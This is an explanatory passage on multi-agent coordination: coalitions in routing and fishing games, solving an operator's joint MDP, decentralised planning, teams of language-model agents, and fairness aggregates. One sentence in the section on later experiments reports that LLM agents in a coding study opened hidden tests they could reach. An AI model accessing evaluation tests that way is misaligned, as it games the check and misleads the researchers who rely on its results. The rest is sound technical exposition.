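A small fleet may not change travel times at all. Wan (2012), in *Coalitions in nonatomic network congestion games*, gives an example with two roads that take $10 + x$ and $1 + 10x$, where $x$ is the fraction of cars on that road. When all the drivers choose for themselves, one in eleven takes the first road and everyone's journey takes 10.09. A fleet of less than a tenth of the cars leaves these times unchanged, because for every car it moves to the first road, an independent driver there switches to the second. The fleet's moves change the times only once no independent driver remains on the first road. A fleet of half the cars that minimises its own time lowers the overall average to 8.82, and control of all the cars lowers it to 8.25. On Pigou's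 roads even a tiny fleet helps, because no independent driver was using the slow road.

### Several fleets, and fleets that merge

If $R$ fleets of equal size divide all the cars on Pigou's roads, and each minimises its own travel time, the variable road carries $R/(R+1)$ of the traffic. The average travel time over all cars is 0.75 with one fleet, 0.778 with two and 0.8125 with three, and approaches 1 as the number of fleets grows. Three fleets that control every car do only as well as one fleet that controls half of them while everyone else drives independently.

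*Fighting for Routes* finds that, with two fleets, the average journey time is longest when each controls half the cars. A fleet with less than a third of the cars puts all of them on the variable road, and the larger fleet partly compensates for this. But the smaller fleet gives its customers shorter journeys, so drivers who can choose their fleet move to it until the shares are equal.

The same study trained one, two or three planners by reinforcement learning on a network with four routes, basing each planner's reward on its own cars' travel time. The total travel times ended close to what the formula for Pigou's roads predicts, which supports the formula only for this network. *Fighting for Routes* extends the formula to all networks by citing a theorem about drivers who act alone, but fleets do not always behave as regularly as such drivers.

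A single fleet of all cars is the operator, so one might expect fewer, larger fleets to be better. Huang, in *Collusion in Atomic Splittable Routing Games*, reports a result by Hayrapetyan, Tardos and Wexler that supports this for parallel roads. If delays are convex, meaning that each extra car slows a road at least as much as the one before, total time never rises when independent drivers form fleets. Under slightly stricter assumptions, Wan proves that everyone's time falls unless the fleets are too small to have an effect. It falls most for independent drivers and least for members of the largest fleet.

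Merging existing fleets can raise the total time, as Huang shows with an example on only three parallel roads. Mergers cannot do this if delays grow linearly with traffic and the network is "well-designed", which means that as traffic grows, the operator's best plan never takes cars off a road. Huang gives counterexamples showing that neither condition can be dropped. If drivers have different origins and destinations, a group that coordinates may even harm itself. Wan cites an example by Cominetti, Correa and Stier-Moses in which one group forms a fleet to cut its own average time, but both that average and the total go up.

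### Separate cars that all minimise the total

*Routing Equilibrium in Mixed-Autonomy Traffic Networks with Altruistic Autonomous Agents* (Yi and Wei, 2026) treats control and objectives separately. Human drivers minimise their own travel time, and autonomous cars minimise everyone's total travel time. Yi and Wei compare one controller that routes all the autonomous cars with autonomous cars that each choose a route. If travel times are convex, both arrangements have the same equilibria.

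An autonomous car that chooses for itself takes the route with the lowest sum of its own travel time and the delay it adds to all the other cars. When no single autonomous car can lower the total travel time by switching, convexity guarantees that no joint rerouting of these cars can lower it either, as long as the human drivers keep to their routes. Without such a guarantee, agents with a shared utility can get stuck in a poor equilibrium that none of them can improve alone. Putting these cars under one controller therefore doesn't change the equilibrium, whereas changing the fleet's objective on Pigou's roads changes the average travel time from 0.8125 to 0.75. This result assumes that the controller acts at the same time as the human drivers. A controller that could commit to its routes first might do better.

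Yi and Wei then ask whether such cars reduce the total travel time. They assume that the travel time on each link is $k f^n + b$, where $f$ is the traffic on the link, $b$ is the time on an empty link and $n$ is the same for every link. Traffic engineers' standard formula has this form.

- **Unchanged:** The total stays the same if every route takes equally long when empty. The autonomous cars then rank the routes exactly as human drivers do.
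- **Improved:** The total cannot rise if no route carries more human drivers than it did before the autonomous cars arrived, and it falls if the overall traffic pattern changes. This is always possible on networks of parallel links joined end to end.
- **Worsened:** Suppose travel times are linear and the route that looks best for the total is one that no human driver uses. The first few autonomous cars take it as a detour. The total rises if the time that each of them loses is more than the time that all the human drivers together save. (Yi and Wei add some technical conditions.)

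In the last case, each autonomous car takes the detour only to lower the total, and would succeed if everyone else kept to their routes. But the human drivers change routes to use the space it frees, which can cancel much of the saving, as happened with Wan's small fleets. In Yi and Wei's example, a network with two intermediate junctions and a slow direct road, the total rises until about 5% of the cars are autonomous. With a different travel time on the direct road, the total falls overall as the autonomous share grows. Yi and Wei also cite a proof by Brown and Marden that any mechanism designed without knowledge of the network will worsen some networks if it improves others.

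### Coalitions of fishing countries

A group of countries can act as an operator for its own members while the other countries choose their own catches. Alderborn and Marín-Solano (2025), in *A Coalitional Great Fish War Model with Quasi-Hyperbolic Discounting*, work out the catches when $m$ of $M$ countries cooperate. The coalition acts like one agent, so the fish war has $k = M - m + 1$ agents, and the share of the stock left in the water is $ab/(k-(k-1)ab)$, as before. Each outsider catches as much as the whole coalition, or $m$ times as much as one member.

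With three countries, $a = 0.5$ and $b = 0.9$, a full pact leaves 45% of the stock in the water. If one country leaves the pact and the other two stay together, the share left drops to 29%, but the country that left gains the equivalent of a 35% larger catch in every season. The remaining two then gain the equivalent of a 15% larger catch by splitting up. The share left falls to 21%, and all three countries end up with the equivalent of a 22% smaller catch than under the pact.

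In *Partial International Coordination in the Great Fish War*, Kwon (2006) found that no coalition of more than two countries can last, however many countries there are. Even a coalition of two lasts only in some cases, and with three countries it requires $ab$ to be above about 0.7. Real agreements often have more members than such models allow, a mismatch that Walker and colleagues call the puzzle of small coalitions. One explanation is that the deserter in the example expected the other two to stay together, and would not have left if it had foreseen the complete collapse. Alderborn and Marín-Solano report that Breton and Keoula found much wider scope for cooperation when countries anticipate one another's departures.

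Alderborn and Marín-Solano offer another explanation, a bias towards the present. Their countries multiply all payoffs after the current season by an extra factor $\beta$, on top of ordinary discounting. With $a$ and $b$ both 0.95, a pact of five countries is unstable without the bias but stable for $\beta$ between about 0.01 and 0.5. The bias makes a departure more destructive. At $\beta = 0.5$, one departure from a full pact cuts the fish left in the water by 15%, compared with 9% without the bias.

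A coalition may also be able to fix its catch before the outsiders choose theirs. It then takes the same share of the stock as a sole owner would, and the outsiders fish what remains. With five countries, three of them in the coalition, and the earlier values of $a$ and $b$, 13% of the stock is left in the water, compared with 21% if everyone chose at the same time and 14% with no coalition. Compared with having no coalition, its members gain almost nothing, and each outsider loses the equivalent of about an eighth of its catch.

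## Solving the operator's problem and carrying out its plan

An operator who can bind every agent still has to find the best joint plan and get the agents to carry it out. The plan becomes harder to find as the number of agents grows, and harder to carry out when the agents choose separately, even if they all share the operator's goal.

### Finding the best joint plan

The operator's Bellman equation has a maximum over joint actions and the sum of the agents' rewards:

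$$V^{*}(s) = \max_{a_1,\dots,a_n}\Big[ \sum_i R_i(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} T(s' \mid s,a)\, V^{*}(s') \Big]$$

Value iteration solves this by repeated substitution. Start with a guess for every state's value, say 0, put the guesses into the right-hand side, and use the results as the next guesses. In the pond, with $\gamma = 0.9$, the first three sweeps go like this:

| Sweep | Both restrain | One overfishes | Both overfish | New value, full pond | New value, empty pond |
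|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| 2 | 9.4 | 7.7 | 6 | 9.4 | 5.4 |
| 3 | 12.46 | 11.66 | 10.86 | 12.46 | 8.46 |

The value after $k$ sweeps is the best total the operator can collect with $k$ steps left. The operator has both agents overfish when one step is left, because the pond's later state no longer affects the total, and has them restrain themselves when two or more are left. The plan is therefore right from the second sweep on, but the values take 79 sweeps to come within 0.01 of their limits, 40 and 36.

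The guesses converge for any MDP. Suppose two sets of guesses differ by at most $d$ in any state. Future values enter the right-hand side multiplied by $\gamma$, and taking a maximum cannot widen the gap, so after one sweep the results differ by at most $\gamma d$. Each sweep of the pond therefore removes at least a tenth of the largest remaining error.

The same equation shows why the operator needs neither randomness nor memory. Given $V^{*}$, each joint action in a state has a single value. Randomising over joint actions gives an average of these values, which cannot exceed the largest. The future depends only on the current state, so the same joint action is best each time that state recurs. Using the history cannot improve the plan, because $k$ steps of value iteration give the best $k$-step total over all plans, and later rewards add at most $\gamma^k$ times a fixed bound, which shrinks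 to zero as $k$ grows.

### How the problem grows

A sweep evaluates every joint action in every state. Ten agents with five actions each have $5^{10} = 9{,}765{,}625$ joint actions per state, and twenty have about $9.5 \times 10^{13}$. Ten robots that can each stand on any of 100 squares have $10^{20}$ possible arrangements, each of which is a separate state. An MDP can be solved in time polynomial in its size, but here that size grows exponentially with the number of agents.

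The operator can avoid checking every joint action when each agent affects only a few others. Suppose the agents stand in a row, each with five actions, and the quantity to maximise is a sum of terms that each involve two neighbours. The operator can then use variable elimination. For each of agent 2's actions, it finds agent 1's best accompanying action and records the result. Agent 1 can then be ignored, and the operator repeats the step with agents 2 and 3, and so on down the row. It then works backwards to find everyone's action. Ten agents need $9 \times 25 = 225$ evaluations and twenty need 475. The method is exact, and it suits a warehouse where robots only get in the way of others in the same aisle. It loses its advantage when almost every agent affects almost every other.

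Even when the reward is a sum of local terms, the long-run value may not be. For example, a robot that blocks its neighbour today may delay the neighbour's neighbour tomorrow. Operators therefore often approximate the value by a sum of local terms and use variable elimination to find the best joint action under that approximation.

If the agents are interchangeable, the operator only needs to know how many take each action. Ten agents can divide themselves among five actions in 1,001 ways, against nearly ten million joint actions. When agents also have states of their own, such as locations, the operator tracks how many are in each state. Mean-field control applies the same idea in the limit of a very large population. The state becomes the share of agents at each location, and the operator's action becomes a rule that sets what share of the agents there take each action. The size of the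 problem no longer depends on the number of agents. The operator's plan for Pigou's two roads was a one-step example, since only the share of cars on the variable road mattered.

The limit only approximates a real group. For mean-field games, in which each agent has its own utility, Garrido-Merchán gives an error proportional to $1/\sqrt{n}$ for $n$ agents. This factor is 0.316 for ten agents and 0.032 for a thousand, and it is multiplied by a constant that depends on the problem. The error comes from chance variation in the make-up of a small group, which also affects an operator's forecast.

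### One shared utility, separate choices

If the operator can send every agent its action at every step, it can carry out its plan directly. If the agents instead choose separately but each one maximises the total, they would still carry out the plan in the pond example. Restraint there raises the total whatever the other agent does, so each agent can choose it without predicting the other.

Other problems are less forgiving. In a game that Garrido-Merchán works through, two agents each choose A, B or C and both receive the same reward:

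| | Other chooses A | Other chooses B | Other chooses C |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | 10 | −20 | 0 |
| **B** | −20 | 6 | 0 |
| **C** | 0 | 0 | 4 |

An operator has both agents choose A and collects 10. Suppose instead that each agent learns alone, by trying actions and averaging the rewards that follow. While the other agent is still choosing at random, A averages $(10 - 20 + 0)/3 = -3.33$, B averages −4.67 and C averages 1.33, so both agents come to choose C. Either would then get 0 instead of 4 by switching alone, so both keep choosing C.

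The agents lose 6 because the best action is also risky, and averaging over an unpredictable partner's choices lowers its expected payoff. The loss does not come from a conflict of interest. When the partner picks B one time in ten, an agent should choose A only if the partner picks A more than 40% of the time. A pair that started out mostly on A would stay there and get 10, so the result depends on how the learning begins.

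Several learning rules counter this by giving more weight to an action's best outcomes. An agent that judges each action by its highest reward so far rates A at 10 and chooses it. That works when rewards are fixed, but when they vary by chance, one lucky result can make a poor action look good. Milder versions raise estimates faster than they lower them, or ignore some of the worst early results.

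None of these rules breaks a tie between optimal plans. If the reward for both choosing B rises from 6 to 10, both choosing A and both choosing B are optimal. If each agent then flips its own coin between A and B, they match half the time and average −5, although each choice belongs to some optimal plan. An operator would pick one plan. Without an operator, the agents can adopt a convention in advance, such as taking the plan that comes first in the alphabet. They can also share a source of randomness. If both look at the same coin and choose A on heads and B on tails, they score 10 every time.

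Trained agents often develop conventions that nobody chose. One pair may settle on A and another on B. Each pair scores 10, but an agent from the first and an agent from the second would score −20 together. The average score of the original pairs does not reveal this, so researchers detect it with cross-play, which pairs agents from separate training runs.

Another way to handle ties is to assume that all agents reason identically, so that agents facing the same problem arrive at the same solution. Xuan, Lesser and Zilberstein (2000) make this assumption in *Communication in Multi-agent Markov Decision Processes*. Copies of one language model come close to satisfying it.

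In *Can LLM Agents Coordinate Without Negotiation?*, Sinishaw, Meriaux and Dudek (2026) tested such copies as controllers of two to six simulated robots that each had to reach a different goal. The robots ranked the goals separately and exchanged rankings once. When several wanted the same goal, each asked its own copy of the model which robot should have it. Every copy received the same distances and payoffs. For five of the seven models tested, the copies agreed at the first attempt in more than 90% of conflicts. The rate was highest for Gemma 4 12B, at 99.0%, and lowest for Llama 3.1 8B, at 60.6%.

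Sinishaw and colleagues compared this with a fixed convention that gives the goal to the lowest-numbered robot. With Gemma 4 12B, the last robot arrived after 13.78 steps on average, against 14.06 under the convention and 13.17 under the best possible assignment. All seven models beat the convention, which guarantees agreement but ignores distances. But the robots did not need a language model for this step. They all had the same data, so a short program that chose the highest-value winner and broke ties by robot number would have given every robot the same answer.

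### When agents see different things

An agreed plan lets the agents break ties the same way, but they may still have different information. Xuan and colleagues illustrate this with two robots that start in opposite corners of a 4×4 grid and must meet as soon as possible. Their moves do not always have the intended result. Each robot sees only its own position, but can have the two share their positions for a fixed penalty.

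If the robots exchange positions at every step, both always know the full state. The problem is then an MDP with 256 states and 25 joint actions, which value iteration solves, and each robot carries out its half of the answer. This reproduces the operator, but many of the messages are unnecessary. Xuan and colleagues propose two cheaper rules:

- **No news is good news:** the robots agree on a meeting square and exchange positions only when a failed move spoils the current plan.
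- **Silent commitment:** they agree on a square and a deadline at the start and never communicate.

The best possible rule may depend on everything a robot has seen, and Xuan and colleagues judged it infeasible to compute even on this small grid.

The number of possible policies grows very quickly with the number of steps. Suppose two agents each have two actions and receive one of two observations after every step. Over three steps, an agent can have $1 + 2 + 4 = 7$ observation histories, and a local policy specifies an action for each, so each agent has $2^7 = 128$ local policies and there are 16,384 pairs of policies. Over five steps there are 31 histories, and each agent has about two billion local policies.

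Bernstein and colleagues proved that planning for two such agents is NEXP-complete when there are fewer steps than states. NEXP is the class of problems whose proposed solutions a computer can check in exponential time, and a complete problem is as hard as any in its class. Planning for one decision-maker with a partial view is PSPACE-complete, which most theorists believe to be easier. The problem for separate agents is also easier when they do not affect one another's states or observations. If each agent also sees its own state and only the reward depends on what they do together, the problem is NP-complete, according to a 2004 result by Becker and colleagues that Garrido-Merchán reports.

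A method that Garrido-Merchán credits to Nayyar and colleagues (2013) nevertheless turns the agents' problem back into an equivalent problem for one decision-maker. It introduces a coordinator who sees only what all the agents know in common. Because a good action depends on private information, the coordinator chooses a prescription for each agent rather than an action. A prescription is a table that assigns an action to every private observation.

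Each of the two rescuers has four possible prescriptions, such as "enter the door your signal points to" or "enter the left door whatever the signal", so the coordinator has 16 pairs to compare. When the penalty for a split is 2, the best plan is for both rescuers to follow their signals. When it is 20, the best plan is for both to enter the same door whatever the signals. In problems with many steps, the coordinator also keeps a running estimate of the state and of the agents' private information, which makes its problem a POMDP.

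No actual coordinator is needed during play, because every agent can work out the prescriptions from the common information and apply its own. Choosing the prescriptions is still hard, though. Three agents with eight possible private observations and four actions have 65,536 prescriptions each, or about $2.8 \times 10^{14}$ combinations at a single step. The method is practical when most information is public. If everything is public, as when robots exchange positions at every step, a prescription is just an action.

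### Training together and acting apart

Engineers who cannot solve such problems exactly usually train the agents in a simulator, where the training program has access to all the information, and then let each agent act on its own observations. In one common design, a central critic estimates the value of every joint action from the full state and guides each agent's learning. The engineers discard the critic once training ends.

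A critic that has all nine rewards of the A, B, C game exactly right can still lead the agents to C, because each agent changes its policy according to what an action is worth given its partner's current behaviour. If the partner is choosing at random, A is still worth −3.33. Garrido-Merchán therefore recommends combining a central critic with a separate method for steering the agents towards the better equilibrium.

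Value factorisation gives each agent a score for each of its own actions and combines the scores into an estimate of the joint value. The widely used method QMIX (2018) requires that this estimate never fall when one agent's score rises, so the agents maximise it together when each picks its own highest-scoring action.

Some games do not meet this requirement. In the A, B, C game, A is better than B when the partner chooses A (10 versus −20), but B is better when the partner chooses B (6 versus −20). No single ranking of an agent's actions fits both cases, so QMIX cannot represent the game however much data it has.

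Central training also cannot give agents information that they will lack when they act. Rescuers trained with access to both signals would still do worse than an operator who sees both signals during the rescue.

### Orchestrators and teams of language models

Companies now divide single tasks among many language-model agents. Often one model, the orchestrator, splits the task, assigns the parts and combines the results. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (Zhang, 2026) models such teams as an extended Dec-POMDP whose orchestrator can also create new agents. Zhang cites Moonshot's report that its Kimi K2.6 coordinates up to 300 sub-agents.

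An orchestrator differs from the operator of the joint-action MDP because it sees only what the workers report, not the full state, and the workers choose their own actions between reports. One agent that does the whole task with all the information is closer to the operator. A useful experiment therefore compares one agent, an orchestrator with workers, and a team of equals.

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, did this with nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on six sets of tasks, testing 260 configurations in all. Every arrangement had the same tools, prompts and maximum total number of reasoning rounds. In the team of equals, the agents debated until they reached a consensus. The table shows average success rates in five of the six sets.

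| Tasks | One agent | Orchestrator and workers | Team of equals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis (Finance Agent) | 34.9% | 63.1% | 60.9% |
| Web research (BrowseComp-Plus) | 31.8% | 31.9% | 34.7% |
| Office tasks (Workbench) | 62.9% | 62.1% | 66.4% |
| Software repair (SWE-bench Verified) | 52.2% | 50.6% | 49.4% |
| Planning in Minecraft (PlanCraft) | 56.8% | 28.2% | 33.2% |

The orchestrated team and the team of equals never differed by more than 5 percentage points, whereas an orchestrated team could do 28 points better or worse than one agent. The most important factor was whether the task split into parallel parts. In financial analysis, one agent could study company filings while another followed the news. Crafting an item in Minecraft took one agent three sequential steps, and an orchestrator gave two workers unnecessary jobs, such as checking an inventory that every agent could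 already see.

On the sixth set, command-line tasks (Terminal-Bench), one agent solved 34.4% and an orchestrated team 27.8%. Kim and colleagues used only 20 tasks per configuration for this set and for software repair, so differences of a few points on either set mean little.

They also fitted a statistical model and concluded that adding agents stops helping once a single agent succeeds on about 45% of tasks. This is a tendency at most, since the team of equals did slightly better than a single agent on office tasks, where the single agent already solved 62.9%. The model picked the best arrangement for 87% of the configurations not used to fit it, but it explained only about 37% of the variation in success.

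The figures most favourable to orchestrators are Kim and colleagues' estimates that errors multiplied 4.4-fold under an orchestrator, 7.8-fold in a team of equals and 17.2-fold among agents that never communicated. These figures measure extra work caused by coordination failures. Multi-agent systems failed at tasks only 1.1 to 1.3 times as often as a single agent, and the error figures did not significantly predict success once the statistical model included the other measures.

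### What later experiments add

A team can look better than a single agent simply because it uses more computation. *When Does LLM Orchestration Pay Off?* (2026) separates studies that give every design the same budget from studies that let each design use what it normally would. It cites Tran and Kiela (2026) as an equal-budget study, in which one agent matched or beat several kinds of team when given the same number of thinking tokens.

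The most direct evidence that dividing work lowers performance comes from coding. *CooperBench* (2026) gave two programming tasks either to one agent or to two agents that had to coordinate. The pair succeeded less often with every model tested, and letting the two communicate did not help. Success fell from 68.6% with two agents to 46.5% with three and 30.0% with four.

Destefanis and Aste (2026), in *When Agents Coordinate*, traced one such failure to a rounding rule split between two agents. Their teams, all running Claude Sonnet 4.6, wrote a chain of eight calculation steps. Teams of two and four agents succeeded in nine runs out of ten. Teams of eight, with one step each, failed all ten runs at the same place. The agent on step 7 had instructions to pass on its tax figure unrounded, and the agent on step 8 had instructions to round everything at the end. All ten teams discussed rounding,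 but none reached agreement. In the smaller teams, one agent wrote both steps.

Destefanis and Aste also tested the effect of telling one agent that it was the coordinator. Messages did not concentrate on that agent, and success did not reliably improve. In the main experiment the agents could open the hidden tests, and many did, so the researchers repeated the key conditions with the tests inaccessible. When all communication had to go through shared files in these repeats, for example, teams with a named coordinator succeeded in 25 of 30 runs and teams without one in 23 of 30. The named coordinator had no power over the others, so the result does not show what an orchestrator that assigns the work would achieve.

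Real central control has its own risks. *Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems* (2026) points out that assigning tasks centrally stops agents from changing the same file at once, but lets one slow worker hold up the whole team. *DynaHMRC* (2026) compares separate planning by several robots with an existing central planner. In that comparison, a wrong central estimate of progress left every robot idle. The decentralised system generally did better, though its developers ran the comparison themselves.

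In *LLM Agents for Deliberative Collaboration*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) isolated the effect of splitting information among agents. They gave 180 tasks, such as planning a menu or allocating jobs, either to one agent with all the information or to two or three agents that each had part of it and shared one reward. The agents in a group could talk for up to six rounds. They scored performance as a percentage of the best possible reward.

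With GPT-5.1 and no external tools, the central agent and the talking agents scored almost the same on menus based on numbers, 96.7 and 95.6. When some of the information came as incomplete verbal descriptions of the guests' tastes, the central agent scored 90.7 and the talking agents 56.0. In job allocation, the central agent scored 91.7 and the talking agents 80.3.

Some weaker models did better as several agents that had to talk than as one agent with all the information. With calculation tools, Qwen3-30B scored 60.0 on job allocation in the first setup and 36.2 in the second, mainly because the single agent proposed impossible allocations more often. Wang and colleagues suggest that conversation gives agents a chance to catch mistakes. A perfect operator would do at least as well as the separate agents, since it could work through the same conversation by itself, so the single agent's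 lower score shows that it fell short of the operator's optimum.

Teams can also learn to divide their work. Xu, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Self-Orchestration in Decentralized Agent Swarms*, trained three small models to make an iron pickaxe in Minecraft, with one specialised in wood, one in mining and one in crafting. At each turn every agent submitted a bid, and the highest bidder acted. Training taught the agents what to do and when to bid. They earned an average reward of 41.5, compared with 20.3 for one model trained with the same amount of computation.

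When Xu and colleagues kept the trained agents but replaced the bidding with other ways of choosing who acts, the best alternative earned 25.4. This comparison probably overstates the advantage of bidding, because the agents had learned their actions alongside it. But a team that took turns in a fixed order throughout training reached only about 15. Xu and colleagues did not test a central orchestrator trained to choose who acts next.

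## Choosing what the operator adds up

So far the operator has maximised the plain sum of the agents' utilities. Choosing a different aggregate can change the best plan, even when the agents and the environment stay the same.

In the pond, suppose the operator weights agent 1's utility by $w$ and agent 2's by $1-w$. If agent 1 overfishes, its immediate gain of 1 adds $w$ to the operator's total. The later loss of 0.9 to each agent subtracts 0.9 whatever $w$ is, because the weights add up to 1. The operator therefore lets agent 1 overfish alone once $w$ is above 0.9. Even with all the weight on agent 1, the operator stops agent 2 from overfishing, because agent 2's overfishing would empty the pond for agent 1.

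### Four ways to combine utilities

Joint restraint gives the two agents equal utilities and the highest total, so the pond example shows little of the disagreement between aggregates. The disagreement is clearer in an example from *Achieving Fairness in Multi-Agent Markov Decision Processes Using Reinforcement Learning* (Ju, Ghosh and Shroff, 2023), where two jobs compete for one machine. Suppose job 1 earns its owner 3 for each step on the machine and job 2 earns its owner 1. The operator decides what share of the time each job gets.

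| What the operator maximises | Job 1's share of the time | Owner 1 earns per step | Owner 2 earns per step | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 1 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Weighted sum, owner 2 counted four times | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Product (Nash welfare) | 1/2 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 2 |
| Worst-off owner's utility | 1/4 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 1.5 |

Maximising a weighted sum cannot single out a compromise here. The whole machine goes to job 1 if owner 2's weight is less than three times owner 1's, and to job 2 if it is more. At exactly three times, every division of the machine scores the same. Fan, Peng and colleagues (2022), in *Welfare and Fairness in Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning*, describe a hypothetical delivery company with this problem. Its software maximises completed deliveries and neglects some places. When the engineers raise the weights on those places, service gets worse elsewhere.

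The product of utilities is called Nash welfare, after John Nash's work on bargaining. Maximising it is the same as maximising the sum of the logarithms, so an equal percentage gain counts equally for every agent. Ju and colleagues place three of the aggregates in one family:

$$\sum_i \frac{V_i^{\,1-\alpha}}{1-\alpha}$$

At $\alpha = 0$ the formula gives the sum. At $\alpha = 1$, where it is undefined, the logarithm replaces it and gives Nash welfare. As $\alpha$ grows, the best plan approaches the one that maximises the worst-off agent's utility.

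An advantage of Nash welfare is that the units used for each owner's earnings don't affect the allocation. If the operator recorded owner 2's earnings in a unit ten times smaller, as 10 instead of 1, maximising the product would still divide the machine's time equally. Maximising the sum would now give all the time to job 2, and maximising the worst-off owner's earnings would give job 1 about 77% of it. The choice of zero does affect the allocation, however. If the operator used the original units but added a fixed outside income of 2 to each owner's earnings, the product would be highest with job 1 on the machine all the time. In Nash's bargaining problem, zero stands for what each side gets if they reach no agreement. For the pond, that could be the 15.79 from joint overfishing.

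The sum is easier to defend when agents can pay one another. The operator could run job 1 all the time and pay each owner 1.5. Owner 1 would then earn as much as when the operator maximises the product, and owner 2 three times as much. Avrachenkov, Cottatellucci and Maggi (2012), in *Cooperative Markov Decision Processes*, extend such payments to environments that change. The operator first promises each agent a share of the best long-run total from every state. At each step it pays the agent its share from the current state minus the discounted expected value of its share from the next state. They prove that the payments at each step equal the agents' total earnings at that step, so the operator never has to borrow.

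Without such payments, maximising the sum can require a large sacrifice from one agent. Xu, Braud and colleagues (2026) point out in *Altruism and Fair Objective in Mixed-Motive Markov games* that it could require a healthy person to give a stranger a kidney, since the stranger gains more than the donor loses. They replace the sum with the sum of logarithms.

Siddique, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Inference-Time Policy Alignment for Fair Reinforcement Learning*, compared two objectives in a simulated field with four crops, treating each crop as a party with its own total. Training with PPO, a standard learning algorithm, to maximise the sum of these totals gave 700, nearly all of it from one crop, and the worst-off crop got 0.01. When they instead trained with a weighted sum that gives the lowest total the largest weight, the next lowest a smaller one, and so on, the unweighted sum fell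 to 483 and the worst-off crop got 52.

The gap of 217 does not measure how much fairness reduces the total, because the sum-trained agent had not found the best total. When Siddique and colleagues adjusted that agent's choices after training, its total rose to 804. The fairer aggregate also did not always lead to a fairer result. With two other learning algorithms, the worst-off crop still got 0.05 or less.

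### Harsanyi's argument for a weighted sum

The economist John Harsanyi argued in 1955 that an operator who accepts a few mild conditions has to use a weighted sum. Pitis (2023), in *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards*, sets out the premises:

- **Rational agents:** each agent ranks uncertain prospects by expected utility.
- **A rational operator:** the operator ranks them by the expected value of some utility of its own.
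- **Pareto indifference:** if every agent is indifferent between two prospects, so is the operator.

The operator's utility must then be $c + \sum_i w_i V_i$, with a constant $c$ and weights $w_i$ that are the same in every state.

In a small example, plan A gives two agents utilities of 1 and 0, plan B gives them 0 and 1, and plan C gives each 0.5 for certain. Each agent is indifferent between C and a fair coin flip between A and B, so the operator must be too. A rational operator values the flip at the average of its values for A and B, so it must value C at that average. The same reasoning applied to all plans makes the operator's utility linear in the agents' utilities.

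An operator that cares about the worst-off agent has to give up one of the premises. If it judges plans by each agent's expected utility, it ranks the coin flip equal to C and above both A and B, but a rational operator never values a gamble above its best possible outcome. If it judges each outcome separately and then averages, it prefers C to the flip, even though both agents are indifferent between them.

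Some people would reject the second premise. If two agents need the same medicine and there is one dose, many people think it fairer to toss a coin than to give the dose to agent 1. An operator that maximises the plain sum ranks the two options equally.

The main objection is that the theorem does not determine the weights. An agent's ranking of gambles fixes its utility function only up to a choice of zero and unit. Doubling one agent's utilities and halving its weight leaves the total unchanged, so "equal weights" has no meaning until someone decides when a gain to one agent is as large as a gain to another. Many economists hold that such comparisons between people are impossible. Ng's *Welfare Economics and Interpersonal Utility Comparisons* defends them on common-sense, conceptual and practical grounds, and draws on Edgeworth's idea of a just perceivable increment of happiness. This increment,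 the smallest improvement a person can notice, would be a natural common unit.

The operator can directly compare the profits of boats or programs that earn money, but adding them up treats an extra euro as equally valuable to a rich owner and a poor one. Even with an agreed unit for comparing utilities, numbers that describe how someone chooses between gambles may be a poor measure of how well that person's life is going.

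Pitis adds two more qualifications. Pareto indifference does not guarantee positive weights, which require the stronger condition that the operator share any preference all the agents share. The theorem also assumes that everyone uses the same probabilities, and it fails if the agents disagree about, for example, how fast the fish will grow back.

### Averages over runs, or each run by itself

An operator who cares about the worst-off agent can maximise either of two quantities, and they lead to different plans. The minimum of expectations is the lowest of the agents' expected totals. The expected minimum is the lowest total in each run, averaged over runs. *AETDICE* (Kim, Suh and colleagues, 2026) uses an example in which three actions give two agents totals of (9, 1), (4, 4) and (1, 9). The table compares a coin flip between the two unequal actions with the equal action.

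| Plan | Minimum of expectations | Expected minimum | Product of expectations | Expected product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coin flip between (9, 1) and (1, 9) | 5 | 1 | 25 | 9 |
| Always (4, 4) | 4 | 4 | 16 | 16 |

The coin flip gives each agent 5 on average, but every run leaves one of them with 1. The expected minimum is never higher than the minimum of expectations, because the agent who is worst off on average is not always worst off in a given run. The action (4, 4) never maximises a weighted sum, since one of the unequal actions always scores at least 5 when the weights add up to 1.

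Which measure is better depends on how often the situation recurs. *It's a matter of timescale* (Mertens, Alegre and colleagues, 2026) contrasts a company that processes many videos a day, for which averages matter, with a patient who undergoes a treatment once. Fan and colleagues choose the expected welfare of single runs, because otherwise a policy that is unfair in every run could count as fair.

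Either way, the ordinary Bellman equation no longer works. It works for a sum because the best way to continue does not depend on what the agents have already received, but for a product it does. If agent 1 in the example had already received 2, the final totals would be (11, 1), (6, 4) or (3, 9), with products of 11, 24 and 27. The best action would then be the third instead of the second, although the state is the same.

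For an aggregate $W$ of each run's totals, the repair is to put the missing information into the state. Siddique and colleagues add each agent's running total, written together as a list $R$, and the discount $\gamma^t$ reached so far. The operator's reward at each step becomes the increase in the aggregate:

$$\tilde r = W(R + \gamma^t r) - W(R)$$

Over a run, these increases add up to $W$ of the final totals minus its value at the starting totals. The operator again solves an ordinary MDP, now without further discounting, and its policy depends on the state, the totals and the time.

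Including running totals in the state makes the state space much larger. Kim and colleagues measured the effect on a 5 × 5 grid with runs of only five steps. Thirty random runs covered 24–32% of the combinations of position, running totals and time that an agent could reach, and a policy learned from them achieved 68–83% of the possible improvement over random behaviour. With a hundred runs, coverage rose to 52–61% and the improvement to 81–87%.

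Assuming P ≠ NP, as nearly all theorists do, Fan and colleagues prove that no efficient planning algorithm can always get arbitrarily close to the highest expected Nash welfare. Their proof uses an operator that hands out one indivisible item per step, so maximising the product of the final totals is the same as dividing a set of goods to maximise Nash welfare, a problem already known to be this hard.

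Running totals do not help with the minimum of expectations, which depends on averages over all possible runs, but this problem is easier. Instead of choosing a policy directly, the operator can choose how often, on average, each action occurs in each state. Each agent's expected utility is a weighted sum of these frequencies, and the constraints that make them consistent with the transition probabilities are also linear. As Ju and colleagues explain, maximising a concave aggregate over the frequencies is a convex optimisation problem, which a computer can solve in polynomial time. The operator can then calculate the policy's probabilities from the frequencies. The best policy may randomise, like the coin flip.

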